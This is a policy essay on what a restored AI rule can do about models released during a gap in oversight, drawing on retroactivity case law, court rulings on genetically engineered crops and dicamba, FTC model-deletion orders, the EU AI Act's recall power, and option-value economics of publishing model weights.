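A plaintiff who asks a court to restore a repealed AI rule would face opposition from developers, who would tell the judge what compliance costs them, and from their customers, who would describe the products they might lose. The plaintiff would have a better chance by asking for something narrow, such as keeping a testing requirement in force only for the few models above a high threshold, because most companies would then have no reason to object.

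## What a restored rule can do about products already released

If a lawsuit or a new government restores a repealed AI rule, companies will already have released products during the gap in oversight. American law usually applies the restored rule to what those companies do next but does not punish them for what they lawfully did during the gap.

Courts have rarely faced this question with AI, but they have several times in farming. Judges annulled the approvals of two genetically engineered crops and a weedkiller after farmers had started using them. Each time, farmers kept most of what they had already planted or bought.

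### Why new rules rarely apply to the past

A colleague repeatedly harassed Barbara Landgraf at a Texas factory. A judge agreed that the harassment was illegal but could not award her damages under the law at the time. Congress changed that law in November 1991, while her appeal was pending, but the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that the change did not apply to her case.

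The Court asks whether a new law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". If it does, judges presume that it covers only later events unless Congress clearly said otherwise. The main reason is fairness, since people should be able to find out what the law is before they act.

Agencies have even less freedom to apply rules retroactively. In 1981 the US health department changed a formula that limited Medicare payments to hospitals. A court struck down the change in 1983 because the department had skipped the public comment period. After taking public comment, the department reissued the same rule in 1984, made it effective from July 1981, and took back more than $2 million from seven hospitals. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the department because an agency can make retroactive rules only if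 Congress expressly allows it.

The department had argued that the annulled rule gave the hospitals fair warning. An agency that restored an AI testing rule could make the same argument about developers, and it would probably lose for the same reason. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, thought retroactive repairs would let agencies ignore the required procedure and fix the problem later.

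Congress has more freedom to act retroactively. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal penalties, but the Supreme Court said in *Landgraf* that the limits on retroactive civil laws are now modest. The Court also recognized that such laws can legitimately aim to stop people from evading a new statute in the period just before it passes, a purpose that fits a regulatory gap well. Congress could therefore impose civil penalties on developers that rushed out a model while a bill was pending, but it would have to state explicitly that the law applies retroactively.

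A rule can also affect past investments without being retroactive. Scalia's example was a tax on future income from trusts set up before the tax existed. He warned that a court might still strike down such a rule as unreasonable if it made a large investment worthless.

Suppose a testing rule lapses in January, a developer releases a model in March, and the rule returns in September. If the developer hosts the model, each day of service is a new act, so the agency can require tests before anyone uses the model in October, but it cannot fine the developer for serving it untested from March to August. If the developer published the weights, the release was complete in March. The agency could make the developer take down the download page, and perhaps regulate cloud companies that run copies, but could not penalize the original release.

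The effect is less clear when a court annuls the repeal itself. The repeal was then unlawful from the start, so the old rule arguably applied all along. A judge would probably still hesitate to punish a developer for relying on an official announcement. In the crop cases, judges took particular care to protect farmers who had relied on unlawful approvals.

### Alfalfa: a ban that left the planted crop alone

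Monsanto engineered alfalfa, a crop grown mainly to feed cattle, to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The US Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) restricts engineered plants until it decides they are not pests. In June 2005 it lifted all restrictions on this alfalfa after a short environmental assessment. Two seed farms and several environmental groups sued about eight months later, arguing that the law required a full study.

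They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so farmers kept planting for about two years. In February 2007 Judge Charles Breyer ruled that APHIS should have done the full study, partly because bees could carry the engineered gene to ordinary alfalfa. The table shows what was in the ground at each step.

| Date | Legal step | Engineered alfalfa in the ground |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | APHIS approves the crop without conditions | Field trials only |
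| March 2007 | Judge Breyer annuls the approval and stops new planting from March 30 | About 220,000 acres, planted by more than 3,000 farmers |
| May 2007 | He extends the ban until APHIS finishes its study | About 200,000 acres for hay and 20,000 for seed, which 76 farmers were growing under contract |
| June 2010 | The Supreme Court overturns the ban, but the approval remains annulled | What was left of the old fields, which usually last three to five years for hay |
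| January 2011 | APHIS approves the crop again without conditions | No limit |

Cowan and Alexander's *Deregulating Genetically Engineered Alfalfa and Sugar Beets* (2013), a report for Congress, gives a later, higher estimate of 263,000 acres and 5,500 growers. Part of the difference may come from the last weeks of planting, since Breyer let farmers who already had seed sow it until March 30. By either estimate, the crop covered only about 1% of American alfalfa land.

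In *Geertson Farms Inc. v. Johanns* (2007), Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found irreparable harm because "contamination cannot be undone". A farmer who had to pull up contaminated alfalfa could not replant it for two to four years. As for the companies, the engineered seed brought in only 15% of revenue at Forage Genetics, which developed it with Monsanto, and both knew about the lawsuit when they chose to sell it. They expected that without a ban, the crop would grow to more than a million acres by 2008.

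Breyer treated the planted fields differently. The plaintiffs did not ask him to destroy the hay crop, and he agreed that this would be too drastic. They did ask him to stop the riskier seed harvest, but he refused because stopping it would break the 76 farmers' contracts. He ordered farmers to clean their equipment and label the harvest, and he made the companies disclose where the fields were so that neighbors could test their own crops.

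The disclosure was possible because every grower had a license from Monsanto, and Forage Genetics had recorded the location of its seed fields and of many hay fields. No developer has a similar list for published weights. Even with the list, APHIS told the court that it could not afford to inspect the 220,000 acres.

### Why the Supreme Court overturned the ban

In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court voted 7 to 1 to overturn a trial court's ban on planting genetically engineered alfalfa. The majority objected that the ban stopped APHIS from approving the crop even on strict conditions. The agency might have allowed planting only in a remote area without ordinary alfalfa and required wide gaps between fields. The risk to the plaintiffs could then have been close to zero, and they could sue again if APHIS proposed something riskier.

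Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, noted that the gene had already spread even from fields under controlled conditions, and that APHIS had little ability to check whether farmers followed the rules. His objection seems strong on the facts, but the majority was deciding whether a judge may rule out every possible compromise in advance, not whether any particular one would work.

The *Geertson* decision changed little for farmers at first, because nobody had appealed the annulment of the crop's approval and planting remained illegal almost everywhere until 2011. *Supreme Court Sets Aside Injunction*, by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, concludes that courts will issue fewer injunctions after *Geertson* but can still annul unlawful approvals. Someone who wants to close a gap in AI oversight should therefore usually ask a court to annul the repeal and leave the agency free to allow low-risk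 releases in the meantime.

### What stayed in the environment

The second approval came almost four years after planting stopped, so researchers could check what remained from the first. Greene, Kesoju and colleagues (2015), in *Occurrence of Transgenic Feral Alfalfa (Medicago sativa subsp. sativa L.)*, surveyed roadsides in seed-growing parts of California, Idaho and Washington, mostly in August and September 2011. Planting had resumed only a few months earlier, and the researchers could recognize young seedlings, so they were confident that almost all the plants they found dated from before the second approval.

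Researchers found wild-growing alfalfa at 404 of 4,580 sites, and 27% of those had plants with the engineered gene. That figure overstates how common the gene was, because they also stopped wherever they saw alfalfa. Of the sites they chose at random, about 1 in 110 had plants with the gene. Most of these plants probably grew from seed that fell off trucks and farm equipment. At some sites the plants lacked the gene but their seeds carried it, which suggests that pollen was also spreading it.

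The share was highest in Fresno County, California, even though the county had only one engineered seed field in the first approval period. The county sprays its roadsides with the chemical in Roundup, which kills ordinary alfalfa but not the engineered kind. The researchers suspected that the spraying had helped the gene spread but had not proved it.

The practical harm may still be small. Greene and colleagues thought such low levels were unlikely to measurably contaminate ordinary seed, and they could not confirm that the wild plants would sustain themselves. The later study *Differential ability of three bee species to move genes via pollen* reports that the gene can persist in the wild and has also turned up in areas that grow only hay. Judge Breyer was therefore right that nobody could fully undo the planting, but that does not show how much damage it did.

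### Sugar beets: too common to withdraw

APHIS approved Monsanto's engineered sugar beets in March 2005, also without a full study. Farmers held back at first because large food companies worried that customers would reject the sugar. But engineered beets covered about 60% of American beet land in the 2008–2009 season and 95% of 1.185 million acres in the next, while a lawsuit against the approval was under way.

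Judge Jeffrey White, in the same court as Breyer, ruled in September 2009 that this approval was unlawful too. But in March 2010 he refused to ban planting of the engineered beets. The plaintiffs had waited five years after the approval to ask for a ban. By then there was not enough ordinary seed to replace the engineered kind, and beets supplied about half of the country's sugar.

Judge White annulled the approval on August 13, 2010, after APHIS had taken no interim measures for almost a year. In the U.S. District Court's *Order Regarding Remedies*, he noted that the Ninth Circuit had let unlawful decisions stand only in limited circumstances, such as when annulling one might cause a species' extinction. He found that disruption to the sugar industry did not justify leaving the approval in place. According to Food Safety News (2010), however, he exempted every beet already in the ground,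 so farmers could harvest and sell the whole crop.

On February 4, 2011, less than six months after the annulment, APHIS conditionally allowed farmers to plant engineered beets for sugar again. Most plant in spring, so the annulment fell between two growing seasons and probably cost them very little. Full approval followed in July 2012. Alfalfa growers, by contrast, could not plant engineered alfalfa for 46 months.

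White went further only once, when he ordered four seed companies to plow under, by December 14, seedlings they had planted in autumn 2010 under new permits. The plaintiffs' lawyers called this a first in Earthjustice's *Federal Court Orders First-Ever Destruction of a GMO Crop*, but the destruction never happened. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order and then reversed it in *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2011), finding no likely irreparable harm. Beets flower only in their second year, and the permits did not allow the seedlings to flower.

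The two crops differed in more than market share. Alfalfa regrows for years and bees pollinate it, while farmers dig up sugar beets before they flower. The Supreme Court had also decided *Geertson* by the time White annulled the sugar beet approval, and that decision made him wary of issuing a ban. But he had already refused a ban in March, three months before *Geertson*, and the modified beets' success had directly caused the shortage of ordinary seed.

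A company can make its product harder to withdraw by growing quickly while a case is pending, especially if the alternatives disappear. A restored AI rule would be easy to apply to a system that 1% of hospitals use. If 95% of them use it and the older software is no longer on sale, the regulator will probably allow a long transition or accept weaker conditions. Breyer's answer was to hold companies responsible for selling a product they knew might become illegal. That works while sales are small, but punishing Monsanto would not have produced ordinary beet seed in 2010.

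Users may also ask legislators for protection. A 2013 spending law required the agriculture secretary to give farmers permits to keep planting an engineered crop if a court annulled its approval. The provision expired at the end of that fiscal year, but while it was in force, a successful lawsuit could not have stopped planting as the alfalfa case did.

### Dicamba: using up existing stocks

Dicamba is a weedkiller that can evaporate after spraying and damage crops on neighboring farms. On June 3, 2020, in the middle of the growing season, the Ninth Circuit annulled the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of three dicamba products for use on growing soybeans and cotton. Farmers had already planted tens of millions of acres with seeds engineered to tolerate dicamba.

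US pesticide law lets the EPA allow continued use of existing stocks when it cancels a product. Five days after the ruling, the agency let farmers spray what they already had until July 31, and the court refused the plaintiffs' request to stop this. The EPA approved new versions in October. When a federal judge in Arizona annulled those approvals on February 6, 2024, the agency took about a week to allow farmers to use existing stocks again, until July 30 at the latest. This time it also let dealers sell packaged stock for several months.

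In both years, farmers used the product for most of a season after a court had found its approval unlawful. The EPA had a reasonable case for allowing this, because farmers had bought seeds expecting to be able to spray and had few good substitutes at short notice. But their neighbors bore the risk of another season of damage, and the allowance rewarded manufacturers for having plenty of stock in place when the court ruled.

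An existing-stocks order eventually stops mattering because farmers use up the weedkiller. Such an order would make some sense for exported AI chips, which wear out or become obsolete, but little sense for model weights. Running a model does not use it up, and every copy can produce more, so a rule that let people keep their existing copies would let them keep the model indefinitely.

### Orders to delete AI models

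The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete AI models. In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum settled FTC allegations that it had misled customers about its face recognition feature and kept photos after people closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. In 2022, the owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, agreed to delete algorithms built on data they had collected without parents' permission.

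A restored rule lacks a retroactive remedy, and these orders don't supply one, because they require the company to have broken a law that was in force when it acted. A developer that released an untested model after a testing rule lapsed would not have broken that rule. The FTC could act only if the developer had broken some other law, for instance by lying to customers about the model's safety.

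A deletion order can be very effective against a hosted model. Once the company erases the weights from its servers, nobody can use the model, and the company cannot quietly bring it back. The main problem is cost. Everalbum's models were small, while a leading developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and have millions of customers. Regulators would face the same difficulty as Judge White and might settle for new safeguards, as the US government did with Fable 5.

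An order to delete a model whose weights have been published could reach the developer's own copies and its download page, but not the copies other people had already made. It could even make matters worse, because the developer would lose the model while others kept it, and would then find it harder to study a flaw or help users fix it. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, went a little further by requiring the chain to tell other companies to delete the system's images and anything built from them. That works only when a company knows who has its data, as Rite Aid did.

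### The EU's power to recall a model

The European Commission can act on a general-purpose AI model after its release without showing that the release was illegal at the time. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

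The power also covers models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, which have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Act's legacy exemption, by contrast, can cover older high-risk systems indefinitely. Applying the duties to older models is not retroactive in the sense of *Landgraf*, because the provider has two years to adapt and would be penalized only for what it did or failed to do afterwards.

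For a hosted model, the three measures would be fairly simple to carry out. A provider could block European users, remove a risky feature or switch the model off. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 took only hours. The provider might prefer to leave the European market, which would protect Europeans from the risks of using the model directly but leave it running elsewhere. The power is probably most useful as a threat. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding.

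Restriction and withdrawal could end the developer's own distribution of published weights, but recall is more difficult. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return, or to take it out of service or disable it. A carmaker can recall a car because it can write to the owners and repair what they bring back. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a warning and offer a safer version, but could not make anyone install it. If it did both, the Commission would struggle to justify fining it for copies that remained in use.

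The Commission also has less leverage over a developer with few sales in Europe. It could fine Google a large share of its revenue, but a Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away might have little income and no office in Europe. European authorities would then have to turn to the organizations that use the model. They could check a bank's or a hospital's system built on it and order changes, but they could not reach people running the model at home.

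## When waiting is worth its cost

Reinstating a rule can do very little about weights that are already published, so the most important decision is whether to publish now or wait until people know more about the danger. Economists studied the same problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on wild land that nobody could later restore.

Under the usual test, a project should go ahead if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that this test is too lenient when the project cannot be undone and better information is coming, and Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion that year. Such a project should also be better than waiting for the information and then deciding. Option value is the value of keeping that choice open.

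### A release over two periods

Suppose a developer could publish the weights of a new model. Society gains 10 from the model in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model turns out to be harmful in the second period. If it does, and people are still using it, society loses 150 in that period instead of gaining 10. Everyone finds out at the start of the second period whether the model is harmful, whatever the developer did in the first.

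| Choice | First period | Second period, if safe (90%) | Second period, if harmful (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 10 | −150 | 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 |
| Wait, and publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Host the model now, and withdraw it if it is harmful | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 9 = 19 |

Publishing now passes the usual test because 4 is greater than zero, but waiting is worth more than twice as much. By waiting, society gives up a gain of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 15. Like Judge Posner's formula for injunctions, this approach compares the expected losses from two mistakes, but it also includes the value of what people can learn before they decide.

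Waiting is better only if 150 times the chance of harm is more than 10, which means the chance must be above 1 in 15 (about 6.7%). At a 5% chance, publishing now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9.5, so an irreversible release can be the right choice even for someone who takes the danger seriously.

Hosting the model is the best choice by far, and the developer could still publish the weights later if the model proved safe. A hosted model may be worth less at first, because people cannot run it offline or adapt it freely. But even if it were worth only 5 in the first period, hosting would total 14, compared with 9 for waiting.

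This works only if hosted use reveals the danger and someone then switches the model off. Testing a hosted model with its safeguards on may reveal little about what people could do with the weights once they remove those safeguards. During a gap in oversight, the developer alone may also decide whether to switch the model off.

### What people learn while they wait

If nobody learns anything by waiting, waiting is worth nothing in this example. Publishing in the second period would have an expected value of 9 − 15 = −6, so a developer who waited would never publish. Publishing at once would be better, with a value of 4, because the first period is harmless. Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting.

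Fisher's mathematics compares two people who both hold back in the first period. One learns the truth before the second period and gets the average of the best choices, E[max(…)]. The other learns nothing and gets the best choice on average, max(E[…]). In the example:

- With learning: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Without learning: the larger of 0 and −6, which is 0

The difference, 9, is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. It cannot be negative, because someone who learns a fact can always ignore it.

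Economists who study business investment use a different measure, the gain from being able to wait instead of having to decide now. In the example, that is 9 − 4 = 5. Fisher treated the two measures as equivalent, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) separates them. The 9 is what the information is worth to a developer that has already held back. The 5 is how much better it is to hold back than to publish, so it is the relevant number for deciding whether to publish.

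Real tests usually give partial information. Suppose testers sometimes miss a harmful model but never flag a safe one as harmful. Waiting is then better than publishing now only if they catch more than two-thirds of harmful models. If the delay cost 3 instead of 10, they would need to catch more than one in five. A long ban on releases without testing would therefore be hard to defend, but a short delay with mediocre tests could easily be worthwhile.

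Some dangers appear only when people use a product. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares "lab learning", which needs no release, with learning from real use. When learning depends on use, wider adoption of an AI system in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm, so a regulator who delays the system's release also postpones finding out whether it is harmful.

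If the regulator can withdraw the model, learning from use is a reason to release it sooner. Suppose the loss of 150 could occur in both periods. Allowing the model for a single period makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 6.25%. If the regulator learns during that period whether the model is harmful, and can then withdraw it, release makes sense up to a chance of about 11.8%, because a safe model will go on producing gains.

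Gans finds that if nobody can withdraw a system, a regulator who would otherwise approve it should be more cautious at first. One who would otherwise refuse it may want to allow a limited release to learn from it. A limited release is often possible with built-in systems, which hospitals can adopt one at a time, and with chips, which a government can license in batches. It is not possible with published weights. A developer could publish a smaller model first, but that might not reveal the dangers of the larger one.

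Gans also explains that lab tests are more likely to work for products that behave much the same in the lab and in the world than for products whose harm depends on how people respond. For example, a short trial could not show whether AI would discourage students over many years. But developers can at least partly test for the dangers that make published weights most worrying, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the argument for learning through use is weakest for the releases that are hardest to undo.

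For companies that buy AI, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying at once, waiting for better models and running a limited pilot. A firm that deploys at once cannot recover its installation costs, and a firm that waits does not learn how AI would work in its own organization. A pilot lets the firm learn this and still abandon the plan. Firms therefore have their own reasons to avoid committing early to a built-in system, even during a gap in oversight.

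### How slowly an economy should adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. Sectors should therefore switch gradually, with the most dangerous ones last.

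In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what those sectors produce with it. If the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

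A better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage it could do grows with its power. And when future gains are very large, a short delay loses only a small part of them, while a disaster could lose much more. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should spread faster.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The results also depend heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6% is worth about 71 today (1 ÷ 0.014), but one that grows at 3.8% is worth 500 (1 ÷ 0.002). Much of the difference between 40 and 60 years comes from choosing a growth rate so close to the discount rate.

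Their model also offers little support for a short pause without testing. One year without a disaster would lower the estimated chance only from 20% to about 19.2%. In the model, people learn as time passes, and testing cannot speed this up.

### Why developers move too early

A developer that pays for only part of the harm will release too soon. If the developer in the first example received all the gains but expected to pay for less than two-thirds of any harm, it would publish now, even though society would do better to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same tendency across an economy. They suggest taxing each sector for the expected harm that its firms would not pay for, or keeping the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

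A gap in oversight makes this worse because the developer may lose its chance to publish when the rule returns. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the restored rule would block the release, whether or not the model is safe. Waiting is then worth 4.5 to the developer instead of 9, and it would publish now unless it expected to pay for more than about 97% of the harm. Society can still gain as much from learning whether the model is safe. A credible promise that safe models could still be published after the gap would remove this extra reason to hurry.

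Developers may also disagree with regulators about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that charging developers for harm after it happens does not solve this problem, because optimistic developers expect to owe little. A company also cannot pay more than it has. A tax charged in advance would have to be higher for optimists, so they would hide their optimism.

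Guerreiro and colleagues would instead have the regulator choose between immediate release and a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it would approve the system or order its withdrawal. They compare this with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 by giving only selected organizations access to its Mythos model.

The main result of Guerreiro and colleagues assumes that a release is reversible. For an irreversible release, they recommend a single decision, allowing it if the expected benefits to society are at least as large as the expected harm. Arrow and Fisher considered this test too lenient, and it would approve the release worth 4 in the first example. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a case in which the second period does not count, so nothing that people learn by then has any value. A developer can avoid the problem by testing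 a hosted version before publishing the weights, because the test is reversible even though publication is not.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator who does not know what the developer is learning. It proposes a fixed fee and a hard limit, below which the developer can experiment freely. Without the limit, a developer that sees no disaster could keep growing slightly more confident and go well past the point where the regulator would have stopped. The regulator should move the limit only when its own view of the danger changes. Forming that view requires experts, so an agency that dismissed its testers during a gap would not know where to set the limit when the rule returned.

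### Arguments against delay

Delay can also cause losses that nobody can undo. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs may be irreversible too.

The example already includes such a loss, since society never recovers the 10 it gives up in the first period. If that first-period gain were more than 15, for instance because the model would prevent many cyberattacks, publishing now would be better. The objection is right that irreversibility alone does not determine whether to wait, but the method still applies.

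*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter against restricting open models, argues that critics underestimate both the benefits of openness and the risks of closed models. According to the letter, openness helps defenders keep up with attackers, lets outsiders find flaws that a developer missed, and lets businesses keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. It adds that closed models can be stolen and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

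*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Many of its signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face hosts the files. But a later copy also lists Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models.

The security argument could change the answer, but only if better-equipped defenders reduced the loss from 150 to below 100. At a loss of 90, for example, publishing now would be worth 10 and waiting would be worth 9. The letter doesn't estimate how much openness helps. Its signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a hosted model, which the developer can change after a harm is demonstrated, but with published weights the demonstration may come too late.

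Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that a government might sometimes have to block a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, he asks for extraordinary evidence on two points:

1. The release would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with the closed models and other tools that people can already use. Catastrophic means mass deaths or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse.
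2. Blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just move access to another country or another website.

As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would. In most cases he would rather regulate each party for what it controls. For example, developers would be responsible for testing, and companies that build products with a model would be responsible for what those products are allowed to do.

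A high standard of proof protects developers from weak or politically motivated orders. The government's case for restricting Fable 5 in June looked thin, and a rule like Buytaert's might have prevented the order. But such a rule would also allow releases that society should delay. In the first example, waiting is better at a 10% chance of harm, which nobody would call extraordinary evidence. At 50%, publishing now would be worth −60 and waiting would be worth 5, yet a regulator who was half sure might not meet the standard. A permanent ban should require strong evidence, but a short delay for testing should require much less.

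Buytaert's second condition is harder to assess, because foreign developers may not wait. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how fears of losing a technology race with China have become an argument against regulation. *AI regulation*, a study of competition between regulators, points out that companies can also leave a country whose rules they dislike.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a foreign developer will publish an equally capable model in the first period. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of 7.5 instead of 15. If the gain of 10 goes to users, they lose only 5 on average by waiting, because half of the time they can use the foreign model, so waiting is still better. Waiting is worse than publishing if the gain is the developer's own income or a national advantage, because the foreign model would not replace that.

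The argument about foreign developers is therefore partly about who gains, and it is strongest when the foreign model already exists. An American developer would prevent very little harm by delaying a model weaker than Kimi K3. Delaying a model clearly ahead of every open one could prevent harm until a rival caught up. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, which is probably enough time to test a model and fix some of the flaws found.

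## Rules and deployments designed for gaps

A few months may be enough time to test a powerful model before open models catch up, but during a gap in oversight no law requires anyone to do so. Lawmakers can write rules so that a repeal opens a smaller gap, or none. Developers and their customers can also set up a deployment so that someone can still change it when the rule returns.

### Repealing a rule only when its replacement starts

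The simplest way to avoid a gap is to keep the old rule in force until the new one begins. The EU did this with its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which became law in May 2016 and gave companies two years to prepare. The 1995 directive it replaced stayed in force until May 25, 2018, the day the new duties began.

Colorado left a gap between its two AI laws. The 2024 act will never take effect, because Governor Polis signed a law replacing it on May 14, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law covers only decisions that businesses make on or after January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). If a lender's software wrongly refused someone a loan in October 2026, neither law would give that person a right to an explanation.

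Keeping the old act until January would have led businesses to set up risk-management programs in June and drop them six months later. It would have been better to keep only what the two laws have in common. Both require businesses to tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision, so that duty could have started on June 30 without wasting anyone's work.

The AI Diffusion Rule was a better candidate for this kind of protection. Congress could require the Commerce Department to keep an export rule until a successor takes effect. Such a law would have preserved the planned control on closed weights in May 2025. The requirement has to come from Congress, because an agency can repeal a condition it wrote itself, and no clause in Executive Order 14110 could have stopped the next president from revoking the order. Even with such a law, officials could have declined to enforce a rule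 they disliked.

An administration could also meet the condition with an almost empty replacement, so the statute would have to list what any successor must contain. If officials never agreed on a successor, the old rule could last for years after everyone had lost confidence in it. A time limit of perhaps 18 months would reduce that risk, but a gap would open if the limit expired before a successor was in place.

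In 2025 the US House passed a moratorium that would have opened a large gap of this kind. It would have overridden most state AI laws and, in the words of the Institute for Law & AI, replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Keeping companies liable during a suspension

Since 1871, a general federal savings clause has preserved penalties that people already owe when Congress repeals a law, unless Congress says otherwise. It covers what a company did before the repeal but not what it does during the gap. When a lawsuit suspends a rule, a more useful clause would pause enforcement during the lawsuit but, if the rule survives, let the government act on what companies did in the meantime.

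Colorado agreed to a stay that protects companies from penalties and even investigation. The order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado expressly covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, so the new law may take effect on January 1, 2027, while the state still cannot penalize anyone for breaking it. The judge wrote that the stay "does not negatively impact nonparties". Job applicants and borrowers might dispute that, but nobody had argued their side.

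A milder order could have ruled out fines but let the state investigate later and require companies to reconsider decisions such as loan refusals. Businesses would then have had a reason to keep records and test their software during the pause.

Courts have not settled whether a state can punish conduct that a court order protected at the time. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), two Supreme Court justices thought an injunction should shield a company from later penalties, a third thought it could not, and the Court did not decide. If the parties write into the order whether later penalties are allowed, both sides at least have notice.

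Liability for acts done under an injunction that is later overturned can do a lot of harm if misused. A 2021 Texas law let people sue over abortions that clinics performed while an injunction was in force, if a higher court later overturned it. When a federal judge blocked the law that October, many clinics still did not resume the abortions it banned, and an appeals court lifted the order two days later. The threat of later liability had deterred abortions that the Constitution, as courts then read it, protected. A similar clause in an AI rule could deter a developer from publishing research that the First Amendment protects, which is a reason to limit the clause to a few grave acts, such as publishing the weights of a very powerful model. The clause would not undo the release, but it would make a developer think harder before using the gap.

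### Exemptions with an end date

Lawmakers could have ended the EU AI Act's exemption for all older high-risk systems on August 2, 2030, the date by which those meant for public authorities must comply. An employer that bought applicant-ranking software in 2027 would then have had about three years to find and switch to a replacement.

Colorado's new AI law gives businesses 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, but that right expires on January 1, 2030, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). This gives companies three years of leniency while they learn the rules.

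An end date doesn't work if legislators postpone it. Companies that have not prepared will ask for more time, and they will probably get it if there are enough of them. American beet farmers, for example, were widely unprepared when genetically engineered seed was the only kind in plentiful supply. Staggering the dates, with the largest companies first, might make an extension less likely, because companies that had already paid to comply would oppose one for their competitors.

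A right to correct mistakes within a set period, such as 60 days, makes little sense for published weights, which a developer can never correct. Any AI law with such a right should exclude irreversible deployments from it.

### A small duty for irreversible acts only

The most important duty during a gap is to test a model before its weights become public. Lawmakers could also put this duty in its own short statute, so that it would stay in force if broader AI rules were repealed.

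A developer that wanted to publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would notify an agency 30 days ahead, hand over the model, and share the results of trying to retrain it for harmful uses. If the agency did nothing within 30 days, the developer could publish. To stop the release, the agency would have to give its reasons in writing and defend them in court. Thirty days is also the longest wait in the White House's voluntary review, and a delay that short does so little harm that even mediocre tests could justify it. The same duty could cover very large shipments of chips, which a government can stop only before delivery.

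A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, comes close. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers above the same threshold would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks "before or when" they deploy it. A developer could therefore post the report and the weights at the same time, leaving nobody time to act on the report before the release. For open-weight models, Congress could fix this by requiring the report at least 30 days before deployment.

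Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would go further and let the government block unsafe models.

A small duty would have partly closed the gap that the White House left when it excluded open models from its review. It would not have applied to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which their developers published from China. A computing threshold also misses some harms. NTIA pointed out in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models far smaller than the ones it was studying. It also feared that restrictions would push talent and investment to more permissive countries, though it thought targeted ones might do less damage.

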